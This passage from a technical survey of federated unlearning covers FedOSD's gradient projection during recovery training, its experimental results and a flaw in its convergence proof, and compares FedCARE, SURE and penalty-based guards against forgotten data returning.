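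FedOSD as written puts that file on every remaining client, because each client computes *a* itself. To avoid this, the clients can upload their weights wᵢ as usual and let the server compute and project gᵢ. Pan and colleagues point out that the two kinds of upload are equivalent, since the server can convert one into the other. But if clients encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the average, the clients must do any per-client projection themselves. Projecting after averaging works in both cases and needs only one copy of w0.

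Storing the direction a instead of w0 gives no extra privacy, because anyone who has a and the weights from which the developer computed it can recover the original model by subtracting one from the other. Normalising a to length 1, as FedCARE does for its classifier head, hides only a single number, the original length of a. The developer should delete w0 and any stored direction once recovery and the final distance measurement are finished.

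Fine-tuning methods that train few weights need a much smaller copy. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weight matrix stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, this means 12,288 trainable weights instead of 589,824. *HermesHFL* (Sun, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA to fine-tune the language model GPT-2 across many clients, and its unlearning mechanism includes an orthogonal steepest descent projection. Distance measured on the thin matrices can be misleading, because reversing the sign of both moves them a long way but leaves their product, and therefore the model, unchanged.

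The arithmetic of the recovery projection is cheap. It takes about a dozen operations per weight once a round, while training on a single image already takes several per weight. Pan and colleagues report the total computing time for 200 rounds, covering both unlearning and recovery:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, 200 rounds | 64 s | 145 s | 613 s |
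| Norm ball | 43 s | 82 s | 343 s |
| FedOSD | 65 s | 149 s | 644 s |

On CIFAR-10, the server used 0.44 seconds of FedOSD's running time, so finding the perpendicular direction adds almost no time. Most of the time gap between FedOSD and the norm-ball method must come from the unlearning stage, where FedOSD needs every client to train instead of only the leaving one.

Each round of FedOSD takes slightly longer than a round of retraining, so FedOSD saves time only if retraining needs more rounds to reach the same accuracy. That is likely when the original model took 2,000 rounds. Li and colleagues criticise FedOSD for depending on all the clients throughout. In their own CIFAR-10 test with ResNet-18, FedOSD took 487 seconds and FedCARE 125, while retraining took 7,892.

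### Where the formula comes from

The projection comes from continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and tends to lose the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which keeps a few examples from each past task and computes the gradient of the loss on each task's examples. If the new task's gradient has a negative dot product with any of these gradients, the next step would probably raise the loss on that past task. GEM then replaces the new gradient with the closest one that has no negative dot product with any of them, which requires solving a small optimisation problem at each such step.

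*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) made this much faster by computing a single reference gradient from a random batch of all the stored examples. This leaves only one condition to meet, so the simple formula in step 5 gives the closest permitted gradient, with the reference gradient in place of a. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied the formula to tasks that a model learns at the same time. When two tasks' gradients conflict, its method, PCGrad, projects each "onto the normal plane" of the other.

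All three methods project when the dot product is negative, but FedOSD projects when it is positive, because it keeps a distance from falling rather than a loss from rising. Replacing a with −a, the gradient of −½|w − w0|², turns FedOSD's test into A-GEM's. The projection formula doesn't change, because the two minus signs cancel. FedOSD therefore uses the same projection as A-GEM, but to protect distance from the original model instead of performance on the old tasks.

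This substitution makes the guarantee stronger. GEM and A-GEM assume that the old tasks' loss is nearly linear over one step and that a few stored examples represent it well, so the loss on an old task can still rise. The distance to w0 has an exact formula and needs no examples. FedOSD also adds rescaling, whereas A-GEM and PCGrad use the shortened gradient as it is. Yu and colleagues show that with two convex losses, PCGrad can stop short of the best solution if the gradients become exactly opposed. They consider this unlikely in practice because random error in batch gradients keeps them from lining up exactly. In FedOSD, rescaling would magnify that random error when g and a nearly coincide.

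## What the projection achieved in the federated experiments

In all of Pan and colleagues' tests, FedOSD restored retained accuracy to within a percentage point of the original model's, or above it. The planted backdoor then worked on at most 5.6% of marked images. Most of the other methods regained similar accuracy, but much of the backdoor returned. FedOSD's projection explains part of that difference, and its gentler unlearning step probably explains much of the rest.

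### The set-up

The tests used four image datasets, each with its own small network. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, was used for MNIST, and a network with three layers of 400 neurons for Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. The CIFAR-10 network had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and the CIFAR-100 network was a variant of ResNet-18. Most tests had ten clients, but additional CIFAR-10 runs had 20 and 50. Depending on the test, each client held data from a fifth of the classes, data from half of them, or an even random share of all the data.

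After 2,000 rounds of original training, each method had 200 rounds for unlearning and recovery combined, and could use at most 100 of them for unlearning. FedRecovery, one of the methods in the comparison, unlearns in a single round, so nearly all of its 200 rounds were recovery. Its model therefore had about twice as many recovery rounds in which to revert as the models of methods that used the full 100 rounds for unlearning.

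Pan and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method and reported the best result, but did not state whether "best" meant the lowest ASR or the highest accuracy. The criterion could affect the comparison, because a higher learning rate takes recovery further in the same number of rounds.

### What came back during recovery

The table covers CIFAR-10 with ten clients that each held half of the classes. The original model had an ASR of 75.4% and a retained accuracy of 65.8%. EWCSGA is gradient ascent with a penalty that limits the size of the update. FedRecovery subtracts a weighted sum of logged past updates from the model.

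| Method | ASR after unlearning | ASR after recovery | Retained accuracy after unlearning | Retained accuracy after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | 0.0% | 60.2% | 38.8% | 65.8% |
| EWCSGA | 0.0% | 59.2% | 38.1% | 65.2% |
| FedRecovery | 10.2% | 59.8% | 47.6% | 64.3% |
| MoDe | 6.6% | 3.5% | 19.9% | 58.2% |
| FedOSD | 0.0% | 1.6% | 60.2% | 65.9% |

In all twelve combinations of image set and data split with ten clients, the ASR rose during recovery under the norm-ball method, EWCSGA and FedRecovery, though by very different amounts. Under the norm-ball method, it rose from 0% to 96.5% on MNIST with half the classes per client, close to the original 99.3%, but only from 10.1% to 19.9% on Fashion-MNIST with evenly mixed data. Under FedOSD, the ASR after recovery was between 0.2% and 4.0% across the twelve combinations.

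FedOSD's ASR also rose during recovery, since it started from zero each time. Some of this rise is harmless, because the retrained reference also has a small ASR. FedOSD finished above the reference in nine of the twelve combinations, but the gaps were small. The largest was on CIFAR-100 with evenly mixed data, where FedOSD had an ASR of 4.0% and the reference 0.4%.

After recovery on CIFAR-10, the norm-ball method and FedOSD had nearly the same average retained accuracy, but accuracy varied more across clients under the norm-ball method (53.8% to 76.6%) than under FedOSD (62.7% to 68.9%). The original model's range was 62.9% to 68.3%, so FedOSD returned each client to roughly its original accuracy.

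During recovery, the distance to w0 shrank under the three methods that reverted, but it did not shrink under FedOSD in any of the three CIFAR-10 splits. The projection prevents the distance from shrinking, so this result only confirms that the code works as intended. The evidence for the method is that the ASR also stayed low.

### Recovery with and without the projection

The comparison above cannot isolate the effect of the projection, because FedOSD also unlearns differently from the other methods. Pan and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, a test that removes one component of a method. They kept FedOSD's unlearning stage but followed it with ordinary recovery, without the projection. This test is the strongest evidence that projection works. Each client again held half of the classes.

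| Image set | Original ASR | ASR after recovery, norm ball | ASR after recovery, FedOSD without projection | ASR after recovery, full FedOSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.7% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 60.2% | 34.0% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 23.7% | 13.8% | 5.6% |

Both versions of FedOSD started recovery with an ASR of zero and the same retained accuracy. The projection then prevented 91% of the backdoor's return on Fashion-MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100.

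Retained accuracy recovered to nearly the same level with and without projection, so weaker recovery does not explain the low ASR of the projected runs. It reached 87.4% with projection and 87.8% without on Fashion-MNIST, 65.9% and 65.5% on CIFAR-10, and 45.8% and 46.2% on CIFAR-100. These are final figures, so projection may still have slowed recovery.

#### How much the unlearning step contributes

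Without projection, FedOSD still reverted much less than the norm-ball method. On CIFAR-10, full FedOSD ended 57.8 points below the norm ball. Changing the unlearning step accounts for 26.2 of those points and adding projection for the other 31.6. On Fashion-MNIST, the unlearning step accounts for 50.1 points and projection for 22.3. This split depends on which change comes first. Pan and colleagues did not run projected recovery after norm-ball unlearning, which would test this, so their results do not show how well projection would work after a more damaging unlearning step.

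The unlearning step probably contributes because it leaves less for recovery training to repair, which weakens the pull back towards w0. After unlearning, retained accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 80.6% under FedOSD and 17.8% under the norm ball.

Which part of the unlearning step helps is less clear. Pan and colleagues tried replacing the perpendicular direction with a plain descent step on the leaving client's new loss. On CIFAR-10, this cut retained accuracy after unlearning from 60.2% to 39.1%, about the same as with the norm ball. Using a random perpendicular direction, instead of the one closest to the leaving client's own, gave 56.6% and left an ASR of 0.9%. They report these variants only up to the end of unlearning, without running recovery, so we can't tell whether the model is less likely to revert because retained accuracy is protected.

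A perpendicular step does not help if it fails to protect the retained data. Pan and colleagues also re-implemented the subspace-based method mentioned earlier and computed its permitted directions from one batch of data per remaining client. On Fashion-MNIST with half the classes per client, retained accuracy was 21.8% after unlearning, and the ASR then rose from 19.8% to 56.3% during recovery.

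#### How stable the numbers are

FedOSD's final ASR differs between the main results and the ablation, although the settings appear to be the same. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.6% in the main results and 2.4% in the ablation, and on CIFAR-100 it is 2.5% and 5.6%. The paper reports how much accuracy varies among clients, but not how much ASR varies between runs. A three-point difference is small compared with the projection's effect on CIFAR-10, which is more than 31 points. The effect on CIFAR-100 is only 8.2 points, so the size of the benefit there is much less certain.

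With 50 clients, the backdoor was so weak from the start that FedOSD's final ASR of 0.2% is hardly evidence that the method works. The run with 20 clients is more useful. Recovery training brought the norm-ball model's ASR back to 22.0%, almost the original 22.6%, while FedOSD's ended at 0.5%.

### Retraining and MoDe as alternatives

In the CIFAR-10 test, FedOSD's retained accuracy was 7.6 points higher than that of the briefly retrained reference model. This result supports only the claim that FedOSD reaches higher accuracy than retraining when both get 200 rounds.

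Even that claim depends on how much each client trains per round. Pan and colleagues repeated the Fashion-MNIST test with five local epochs per round instead of one, and retraining caught up in two of the three splits. The table shows retained accuracy after all 200 rounds, with the ASR in brackets.

| Data split | Retraining | MoDe | FedOSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes per client | 75.3% (0.3%) | 75.4% (0.4%) | 84.0% (0.7%) |
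| Five classes per client | 86.1% (0.2%) | 86.5% (0.2%) | 86.4% (3.2%) |
| Evenly mixed | 89.6% (0.1%) | 89.8% (0.2%) | 89.4% (0.7%) |

With five classes per client or evenly mixed data, a developer would have done better to retrain. Retraining took the same number of rounds, gave nearly the same accuracy and left no doubt about whether the forgotten data still influenced the model. FedOSD was worth using only when each client held two classes, where it was almost nine points more accurate than retraining. It therefore makes sense to check how accurate retraining gets in the planned number of rounds before setting up a projected recovery.

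MoDe is evidence that a method can avoid reverting without projection. In the twelve main combinations, its ASR never rose by more than about one point during recovery and usually fell. Its weakness was accuracy, which ended at 58.2% on CIFAR-10 with half the classes per client, close to the reference's 58.3%. This is unsurprising, since a retrained second model guides its unlearning.

That second model also requires a lot of communication. *Split Federated Unlearning* reports that one removal from a ResNet-18 needs 449 gigabytes of communication with MoDe and 213 with FedOSD, when both the clients' and the server's parts of the model can change. Projection is useful mainly because it lets a developer keep the original model's accuracy without needing a second model.

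### Tests without a backdoor

Because a low ASR is weak evidence about the leaving client's real photographs, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, tested FedOSD on ordinary images instead. Ten clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 with unevenly distributed classes, and one of them left. (Li and colleagues tested FedOSD too, and their results come up with the projection's failures below.)

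Wei and colleagues gave each of the leaving client's images a memorisation score:

score = P(original model is right) − average P(retrained models are right).

An image scores 0.8 if the original model always classifies it correctly and the retrained models do so a fifth of the time. The score is high when the model had to train on that image, or others from the same client, to classify it correctly, and low when the other clients' data were enough. The next table gives accuracy on the leaving client's images, grouped by score. FedMemPrune, the researchers' own method, resets the weights that the remaining clients' updates change least and then trains on the retained data.

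| Leaving client's images | Retrained reference | Norm ball | FedOSD | FedMemPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 5% | 21.7% | 50.9% | 56.1% | 27.3% |
| Next 5% | 22.9% | 43.0% | 43.2% | 27.4% |
| Next 5% | 26.1% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 29.7% |
| Next 5% | 29.1% | 46.2% | 38.3% | 30.4% |
| Least memorised 80% | 65.3% | 64.2% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
| All images | 61.3% | 64.1% | 61.5% | 60.4% |

Across all the images, FedOSD's accuracy differed from the reference by only 0.2 points, but on the most memorised 5% it was 34 points too high. FedOSD did no better on those images than the norm-ball method, whose score was lower, though the difference was within the variation between runs. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of exactly these images, because a model trained on the other clients' data would get most of them wrong.

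How the groups were chosen could exaggerate the gap. An image enters the top group partly because retrained models misclassified it, which lowers the reference's accuracy if the same models were used both to group the images and to measure that accuracy. This cannot explain most of the 34-point gap, because FedMemPrune was not used to choose the images and still scored only 27.3%.

Wei and colleagues report results only for the finished models, so the memory may have survived FedOSD's unlearning stage or returned during recovery. It seems more likely to have returned, because the unlearning stage pushes the probability of the correct label towards zero on all the leaving client's images. If so, it returned even though the projection kept the weights from moving closer to w0. FedOSD was also less accurate than the retrained model on general test images (59.6% against 63.9%). Pan and colleagues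 found the reverse on retained data, where FedOSD was more accurate than their briefly trained reference.

*Split Federated Unlearning* adapted FedOSD to models divided between clients and a server. The task was to remove a whole class from every client's data. On CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 with both parts of the model free to change, FedOSD came closest of all the methods to the retrained reference. Its accuracy was 0% on the removed class and 70.6% on the full test set, against 69.6% for the reference. On MNIST it failed. The model still recognised 99.3% of images from the removed class, while the reference recognised none. The published scores are again for finished models only, so it is unclear whether the adapted unlearning stage failed on MNIST or recovery training undid it.

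The same researchers also removed single clients whose classes no other client held. FedOSD did well on CIFAR-10, with almost 0% accuracy on the leaving client's data, but this is an easy test. Wei and colleagues found that continuing to train on the retained data is enough to make a model forget the leaving client's data when the two have nothing in common.

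## Where the projection fails and what can be added to it

Gradient projection stops the weights from moving closer to w0 during recovery training, but the model can still recover forgotten data while its distance from w0 stays constant. Projection can also keep the loss on retained data above its minimum if the only good solutions lie close to w0.

### Losing forgetting at a constant distance

In the two-direction example, projection raised y as recovery lowered x, and y counted towards forgetting. A real network has many other directions in which the weights could move instead. We can represent these with a third entry, z, that affects neither the retained loss, which is still ½x², nor forgetting, which is still x + y. If unlearning leaves the model at (0.8, 0.1, 0.592), it is at distance 1 from w0 and has a forgetting value of 0.9.

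The gradient of the retained loss is (0.8, 0, 0), and projection turns it into (0.288, −0.064, −0.379). A step against the projected gradient lowers x and raises y and z, with z rising about six times as much as y. Both always grow in proportion to their current size, so most of the compensation for the shrinking x goes into z, a direction unrelated to forgetting. The table shows where recovery ends if the steps are very small.

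| Recovery | End point | Distance to w0 | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0.1, 0.592) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Projected, direction recomputed each step | (0, 0.167, 0.986) | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Projected, fixed direction | (0, 0.278, 1.644) | 1.67 | 0.278 |

Under FedOSD's rule (second row), the distance stays at 1 while forgetting falls from 0.9 to 0.167. Rescaling would change the speed but not the path. The stricter fixed direction also loses most of the forgetting, even though the model ends much further from w0 than it started.

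In both examples, FedOSD's rule multiplies the y that ordinary recovery would have left by 1/√(1 − 0.8²) = 1.67. This raises y from 0.6 to 1.0 in the two-direction example, but only from 0.1 to 0.167 here. Projection therefore helps most when much of the forgetting already lies in directions that training on the retained data does not reverse.

Projection prevented only 8% of the loss of forgetting in this example, compared with 93% of the backdoor's return in the CIFAR-10 ablation by Pan and colleagues. The example shows that projection can perform this poorly, but not that it usually does.

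A test in *Split Federated Unlearning* may be a real case of this failure. The test removed one of ten clients from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with the data evenly mixed among clients. The adapted version of FedOSD still classified 97.4% of that client's training images correctly, compared with about 54% for the retrained reference. Membership inference scored 77.7%, compared with about 50% for the reference. On the same image set, also with evenly mixed data, Pan and colleagues had measured an ASR of only 4.0%, which looked like success. These scores, too, are only for finished models, so the memory may have survived the unlearning stage.

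### The error in the convergence proof

Pan and colleagues offer a proof that projected recovery converges to the minimum of the retained loss. One step is wrong, and the conclusion does not follow from the assumptions.

They assume that each remaining client's loss is smooth and strongly convex. Such a loss is a bowl whose curvature stays between two positive limits, so the average loss has exactly one minimum, w\*. If ḡ is the clients' average gradient before projection and ḡ′ the average after it, one recovery step gives

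|new w − w\*|² = |w − w\* − ηḡ|² + 2η(w − w\* − ηḡ) · (ḡ − ḡ′) + η²|ḡ − ḡ′|².

The first term on the right is the result of an ordinary training step. The second is the main effect of projection on progress towards w\*, and the proof sets its expected value to zero without justification. A term like this vanishes in proofs about training on random batches because the random errors average out, but projection always removes the part of the gradient that leads back to w0.

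If w\* = w0 and every client projects without rescaling, the second term is 2η(ḡ · a), apart from a much smaller part in η². The first term contains −2η(ḡ · a), which is the progress that ordinary training would make. The two cancel, so the model gets no closer to the minimum. (A later step treats the clients' projection errors as independent, although the removed parts all lie along a. That mistake changes only a constant.)

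The simplest counterexample is the retained loss ½|w − w0|². It satisfies all the assumptions, and its gradient is w − w0, which is the anchor direction. Projection removes the whole gradient, so the model stays where it is and the loss never falls. Any step perpendicular to that direction would increase the distance from w0 and therefore the loss.

The same problem arises whenever the minimum is closer to w0 than the unlearned model is. Suppose that recovery starts at distance D from w0 and the minimum is at a smaller distance d. The model can never get closer to the minimum than D − d. If the curvature is at least μ, the retained loss therefore stays above its minimum by at least

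(μ/2)(D − d)².

With μ = 1, D = 1 and d = 0.2, this gap is 0.32, however long recovery lasts. Under strong convexity, this situation is also typical after unlearning, because the original model did well on the retained data and so the only minimum is probably near w0.

Pan and colleagues address a related worry in their main text, arguing that the method still works on a complex loss surface because projection can steer the model towards other local minima. This is reasonable for large networks, which usually have many sets of weights that fit the same data. The two-direction example has a line of minima, and projected recovery reached one of them without approaching w0. In the paper's experiments, retained accuracy also returned to within a point of its original level.

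But the argument does not fix the proof, since a strongly convex loss has no other minima. It also does not guarantee that projection will find another minimum when one exists. Recovery stops wherever the retained gradient points exactly along a, even if the loss there is still high and a better solution lies beyond a ridge. A new minimum may also still contain the forgotten data. The point (0, 0.167, 0.986) is one such minimum, and most of the forgetting is undone there.

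A developer can detect a stall by tracking the retained loss and the cosine between a and the retained gradient, averaged over many batches. If the loss levels off too high while the cosine approaches 1, the projection is blocking the remaining improvement. More rounds are then unlikely to help, and the developer can either use a different unlearning step or retrain the model.

### Freezing layers and filtering the rest

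FedCARE, the method by Li and colleagues, limits which weights recovery can change by freezing the feature layers. It also limits the direction of changes to the classifier head with the server's fixed-direction filter.

The server needs to keep only the original head for the filter, not all of w0. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the head has 5,130 of the roughly 11 million weights.

The three-direction example suggests why the two guards work better together. Freezing z and projecting only x and y, with the direction recomputed at each step, would take the model to (0, 0.81, 0.592). Forgetting would end at 0.81 instead of 0.167, because the compensation for x could no longer go into z. Freezing z without projection would leave forgetting at 0.1, the same as ordinary recovery. With z frozen, a fixed direction like FedCARE's would be much stricter and would push y to 6.5. A strict filter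 on a small set of weights can therefore require a very large move to repair the retained loss.

Li and colleagues tested each guard separately on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and ten clients with very uneven data.

| Recovery | ASR | Membership inference | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.8% | 57.1% | 81.7% |
| Filter only | 29.6% | 55.4% | 82.7% |
| Frozen layers only | 20.7% | 51.7% | 81.2% |
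| Both | 0.0% | 50.4% | 81.3% |
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 50.2% | 81.6% |

"Other classes" are those outside the leaving client's data. The paper's ablation table puts the full method's entries in the wrong columns, so the membership score given here for that method comes from the main comparison. Neither this error nor the conflicting ASR for the filter alone, mentioned earlier, changes the order of the results. Each guard alone reduced the backdoor's return, but only the combination stopped it, with accuracy about 1.4 points lower than with the filter alone.

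In the run with frozen layers but no filter, training the head alone brought the ASR to 20.7%, so the frozen layers must still have responded to the backdoor's mark after unlearning. In the full method, those layers go through the same unlearning and stay frozen, so FedCARE may work by keeping the head from using the old features rather than by removing them. The last-layer test by Dehghani and colleagues would be a good check because it retrains the part that could bring those features back into use.

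#### What the frozen layers require

Recovery cannot repair frozen layers, so the unlearning step must not damage them much. FedCARE protects them with synthetic images. The server trains a generator to produce images that the original model assigns to each class, and the leaving client uses these as a substitute for the other clients' data. The client then runs gradient ascent on its own data, removing the part of any step that would raise the loss on the synthetic images.

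When Li and colleagues left out this protection, the ASR still ended at zero, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 77.2%. The quality of the generator also matters, because good guards during recovery do not make up for a poor unlearning step. With batch normalisation, which relies on statistics that are unreliable when clients hold very different data, the final ASR was 33.5% even with both recovery guards.

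The generator may itself be a privacy problem. The server trains it once, from a model that has learned the leaving client's data, and keeps it for future requests, so its images could carry some of the influence the client asked to remove. A cautious developer would train a new generator after each removal and delete the old one.

#### FedCARE, FedOSD and NoT compared

The next table gives the main CIFAR-10 results from Li and colleagues. The ASR comes from separate runs with a planted backdoor.

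| Method | ASR | Membership inference | Accuracy on the leaving client's classes | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 50.3% | 78.6% | 81.6% |
| MoDe | 25.9% | 60.5% | 62.5% | 77.8% |
| NoT | 38.6% | 57.4% | 77.5% | 81.6% |
| FedOSD | 0.0% | 54.1% | 73.3% | 83.1% |
| FedCARE | 0.0% | 50.4% | 78.5% | 81.3% |

FedOSD removed the backdoor completely, but membership inference still identified the forget data somewhat more often than with the reference. The gap was 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and ranged from 3.3 to 6.0 across the four image sets. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that FedOSD leaves the most memorised images largely intact. The comparison has no score from before recovery, so projection may not be what failed.

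NoT nearly matched the reference on both accuracy measures, yet the backdoor still worked on 38.6% of marked images. The later training evidently restored much of the old behaviour despite the negated layer. In another test, the clients removed one class from their data. NoT still recognised 54.1% of the images in that class, compared with 2.8% for FedOSD and none for FedCARE.

FedCARE did less well in the class-removal tests of *Split Federated Unlearning*. With both parts of the model free to change, it still recognised 91.8% of the removed class on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it recognised an average of 15.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points. In the CIFAR-100 test with evenly mixed data, it classified 98.8% of the leaving client's training images correctly, slightly more than FedOSD. The adaptation may have weakened the method, but these results are a good reason to retest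 the zeros in the original paper before relying on them.

### Slowing down the weights that matter to the forget data

Freezing a layer treats all its weights alike. *Split Federated Unlearning* proposes a graded alternative in its SURE method. Before unlearning, the clients give each weight two scores between 0 and 1. R_F measures how strongly the weight affects the loss on the forget data, and R_R measures the same for the retained data. Both scores are computed from the average squared gradient multiplied by the squared weight. R_R is lower for weights whose importance varies a lot between clients.

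SURE unlearns by changing weights in the single layer with the highest average R_F. During recovery, it then multiplies each weight's gradient by

(1 + β_R R_R)(1 − β_F R_F),

with β_R = 0.25 and β_F = 0.75 by default. A weight that matters only to the forget data (R_F = 1, R_R = 0) learns at a quarter of the normal speed. One that matters only to the retained data learns at 1.25 times the normal speed, and one with the maximum score for both at 0.31 times.

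This delays reverting but doesn't prevent it. If the gradient stays roughly constant, the slowest weights move as far in 40 rounds as they would normally move in 10. The guard therefore suits a short recovery, which SURE limits to 40 rounds.

The evidence that weighting the gradients helps is weak. On CIFAR-10, when both parts of the model could change, accuracy on the leaving client's data was 65.3% with weighted gradients, 66.9% with ordinary recovery and 64.1% for the reference. When only the server's part could change, the figures were 67.4%, 71.0% and 65.4%. Weighting brought accuracy closer to the reference in both cases, but the standard deviations over three runs were as high as 4.9 points. Ordinary recovery also ended fairly close to the reference, so there was little reverting to prevent.

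Both halves of the formula seem necessary. When both parts of the model were free to change, slowing the forget-related weights without speeding up the retained-data weights cut test accuracy from 77.4% to 72.4%. Speeding up only the retained-data weights raised accuracy on the leaving client's data to 70.1%.

SURE also has an optional penalty that a developer should leave out. It adds

(λ_F/2) Σ R_F (w − w0)²

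to the recovery loss, summed over the weights. This is an anchor term that pulls hardest on the weights most important to the forget data, and it pulls them towards the original model. It therefore encourages exactly the reverting that the weighted gradients are meant to slow. Setting λ_F to zero avoids the problem. To stabilise those weights, the penalty should measure their distance from the unlearned model instead.

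### Protecting the forget loss

All the guards so far constrain the weights, but the developer cares about how the model behaves on the forget data. If those data are available during recovery, projection can protect forgetting directly. In the three-direction example, the gradient of forgetting is (1, 1, 0). Removing the recovery gradient's component along that direction takes the model to (0, 0.9, 0.592), which fully repairs the retained loss and keeps forgetting at 0.9.

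Cheng, Li and colleagues tried this on real networks and found a new problem in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026). They trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, then made it forget aquarium fish, one of five classes in the fish group. The first stage raised the loss on aquarium fish while protecting the 95 classes outside the group, but it damaged the other four classes of fish. The second stage retrained the network to recover those four, with the gradient projected to be perpendicular to the gradients of the average forget loss and the loss on the 95 classes outside the group.

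The model began to recognise aquarium fish again, even though the average forget loss stayed steady. Training on the other fish lowered the loss for the aquarium fish that resembled them, while the loss for less similar ones rose and offset the drop. For example, if two images each have a loss of 5, the model almost certainly gets both wrong. If their losses change to 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model now gets the first one right.

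The remedy is a penalty on changes in the distribution of losses. The penalty is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the forget examples' losses before recovery and their losses at the current weights. This equals the average squared difference between the two lists when each is sorted and their entries are paired in order. In the example with two images, the lists (5, 5) and (0.1, 9.9) give (4.9² + 4.9²)/2 ≈ 24. Cheng and colleagues combine this value with the average loss in equal parts, and project the recovery gradient to be perpendicular to the gradient of the combination.

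After recovery without the penalty, the model recognised 18.9% of the aquarium fish in the training set and 14.3% of those in the test set. The penalty reduced these figures to 0% and 2.3%. It also lowered test accuracy on the other four classes of fish from 87.0% to 78.2%, compared with 80.0% for the original model.

Their analysis also shows how deep the forgetting must be before the guard can promise much. With n classes, the model can only get an example right if its loss is at most ln n, which is 3.0 for 20 classes. Suppose that every forget example has a loss of at least m after unlearning, and that recovery keeps the combined quantity exactly constant. With equal parts of the average and the penalty, accuracy on the forget data is then at most

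1/(m − ln n)².

This gives 4% for m = 8 but 25% for m = 5. A model that has only just started to get the forget data wrong has little protection.

The method is designed to make performance on the forget data as low as possible, which suits harmful content. For erasure requests, the goal is instead to match a reference model retrained without that data, and a model that never saw aquarium fish would still put many of them in the fish group. For these requests, a developer could use the losses on similar unseen examples as the target distribution, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

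### Penalising outputs that move back

A penalty can also apply to individual outputs. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) develops one for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. The paper addresses a series of deletion requests, where training for one deletion can undo an earlier one. It does not study recovery training, but the idea would carry over.

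For each deleted image, they make several noisy copies and record the model's output on each copy before and after the deletion. If y⁻ is the output before, y⁺ the output after, and d = y⁺ − y⁻, then a later output y has the margin

m = (y − y⁺) · d / |d|.

A negative margin means the output has moved back towards its value before the deletion. The penalty is m² when m is negative and zero otherwise. Suppose the deletion moved an output from (0, 0) to (3, 4). A later output of (3, 1.5) has a margin of −2 and a penalty of 4. An output of (7, 1) has a margin of zero and no penalty, because it moved at right angles to the shift made by the deletion.

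This penalty applies FedOSD's one-sided idea to outputs instead of weights. It allows any movement that does not reverse the change in the output, just as FedOSD allows any movement that does not reduce the distance to w0. In the three-direction example, a penalty that acts only when x + y falls below 0.9 would lead recovery to (0, 0.9, 0.592), with no loss of forgetting.

Jeong and colleagues correct for at most one noisy copy per training step and limit the size of the correction, so an output can still drift back for a while. After 50 deletions from a model of celebrity faces, adding the penalty to an existing method lowered the average similarity between reconstructed and deleted images from 0.411 to 0.397. The standard deviation over three runs was about 0.07, so this is little evidence of better forgetting. The image quality score improved more, from 31.5 to 25.5 (lower is better),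 but that difference was also within the variation between runs.

Another drawback is that the stored record contains noisy copies of the deleted image, and a copy with little noise could still reveal it. Anyone who uses gradient projection during recovery should delete the record when recovery ends. With a series of deletion requests, however, the record must be kept as long as it is needed to protect earlier deletions.

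Penalties on the forget data's losses or outputs can also block ordinary generalisation along with reverting, because they oppose any improvement on the forget data, whatever its cause. A retrained reference may gain several points on that data from the same recovery training, and a model trained with a strict penalty would then score below it.

### Which guard to add for which symptom

What to add to the projection depends on the measurements taken during a projected recovery. In the table, a rise in forget performance means a rise beyond what the reference gains from the same training.

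| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget performance is too high before recovery starts | The unlearning step failed | A better unlearning step | Usually the forget data |
| Forget performance rises while the distance to w0 holds | The influence is returning in directions that the projection leaves open | Freezing the feature layers and filtering the head | Feature layers that unlearning has not damaged |
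| The same, but the feature layers need repair | Shared weights serve both kinds of data | Importance-weighted gradients and a short recovery | The forget data once, before unlearning |
| The average forget loss holds, but some forget examples are correct again | The losses are spreading apart | A penalty on the distribution of losses | The forget data throughout recovery |
| Outputs on particular deleted examples move back, or a later deletion undoes an earlier one | Training is reversing specific changes in the outputs | A one-sided penalty on those outputs | Stored inputs and outputs for the deleted examples |
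| The retained loss stalls and its gradient lines up with a | The nearest good solution is too close to w0 | A larger unlearning step, or retraining | More retained data and computing time |

In federated learning, the penalties on losses and outputs can be used only if the leaving client agrees to take part for longer. Otherwise, freezing and filtering is the most practical addition, since the remaining clients and the server can do it without the leaving client.

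It is best to add one guard at a time and restart recovery from the same unlearned model each time, so that any change in the result has a clear cause. As with unlearning steps, the runs should reach equal retained accuracy before the comparison.

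## Forgotten knowledge returning in language models

In federated learning, the people who remove the data also plan the recovery training, but this is rarely true of language models. A company removes a set of facts or an ability from its model, rather than one client's data, and then releases the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. Customers train the model further on their own documents and may not know that anything was removed. Researchers call it benign relearning when this training restores the forgotten knowledge even though the documents do not contain it.

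There is usually no retrained model to compare against either. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) explain that retraining costs too much, the original training data may be unavailable, and tracing a model's knowledge to particular documents may be impossible. They add that it is unclear how a good unlearned model should answer a question about the forgotten subject. A retrained model might make something up, while a stock reply such as "I don't know" can reveal what was removed.

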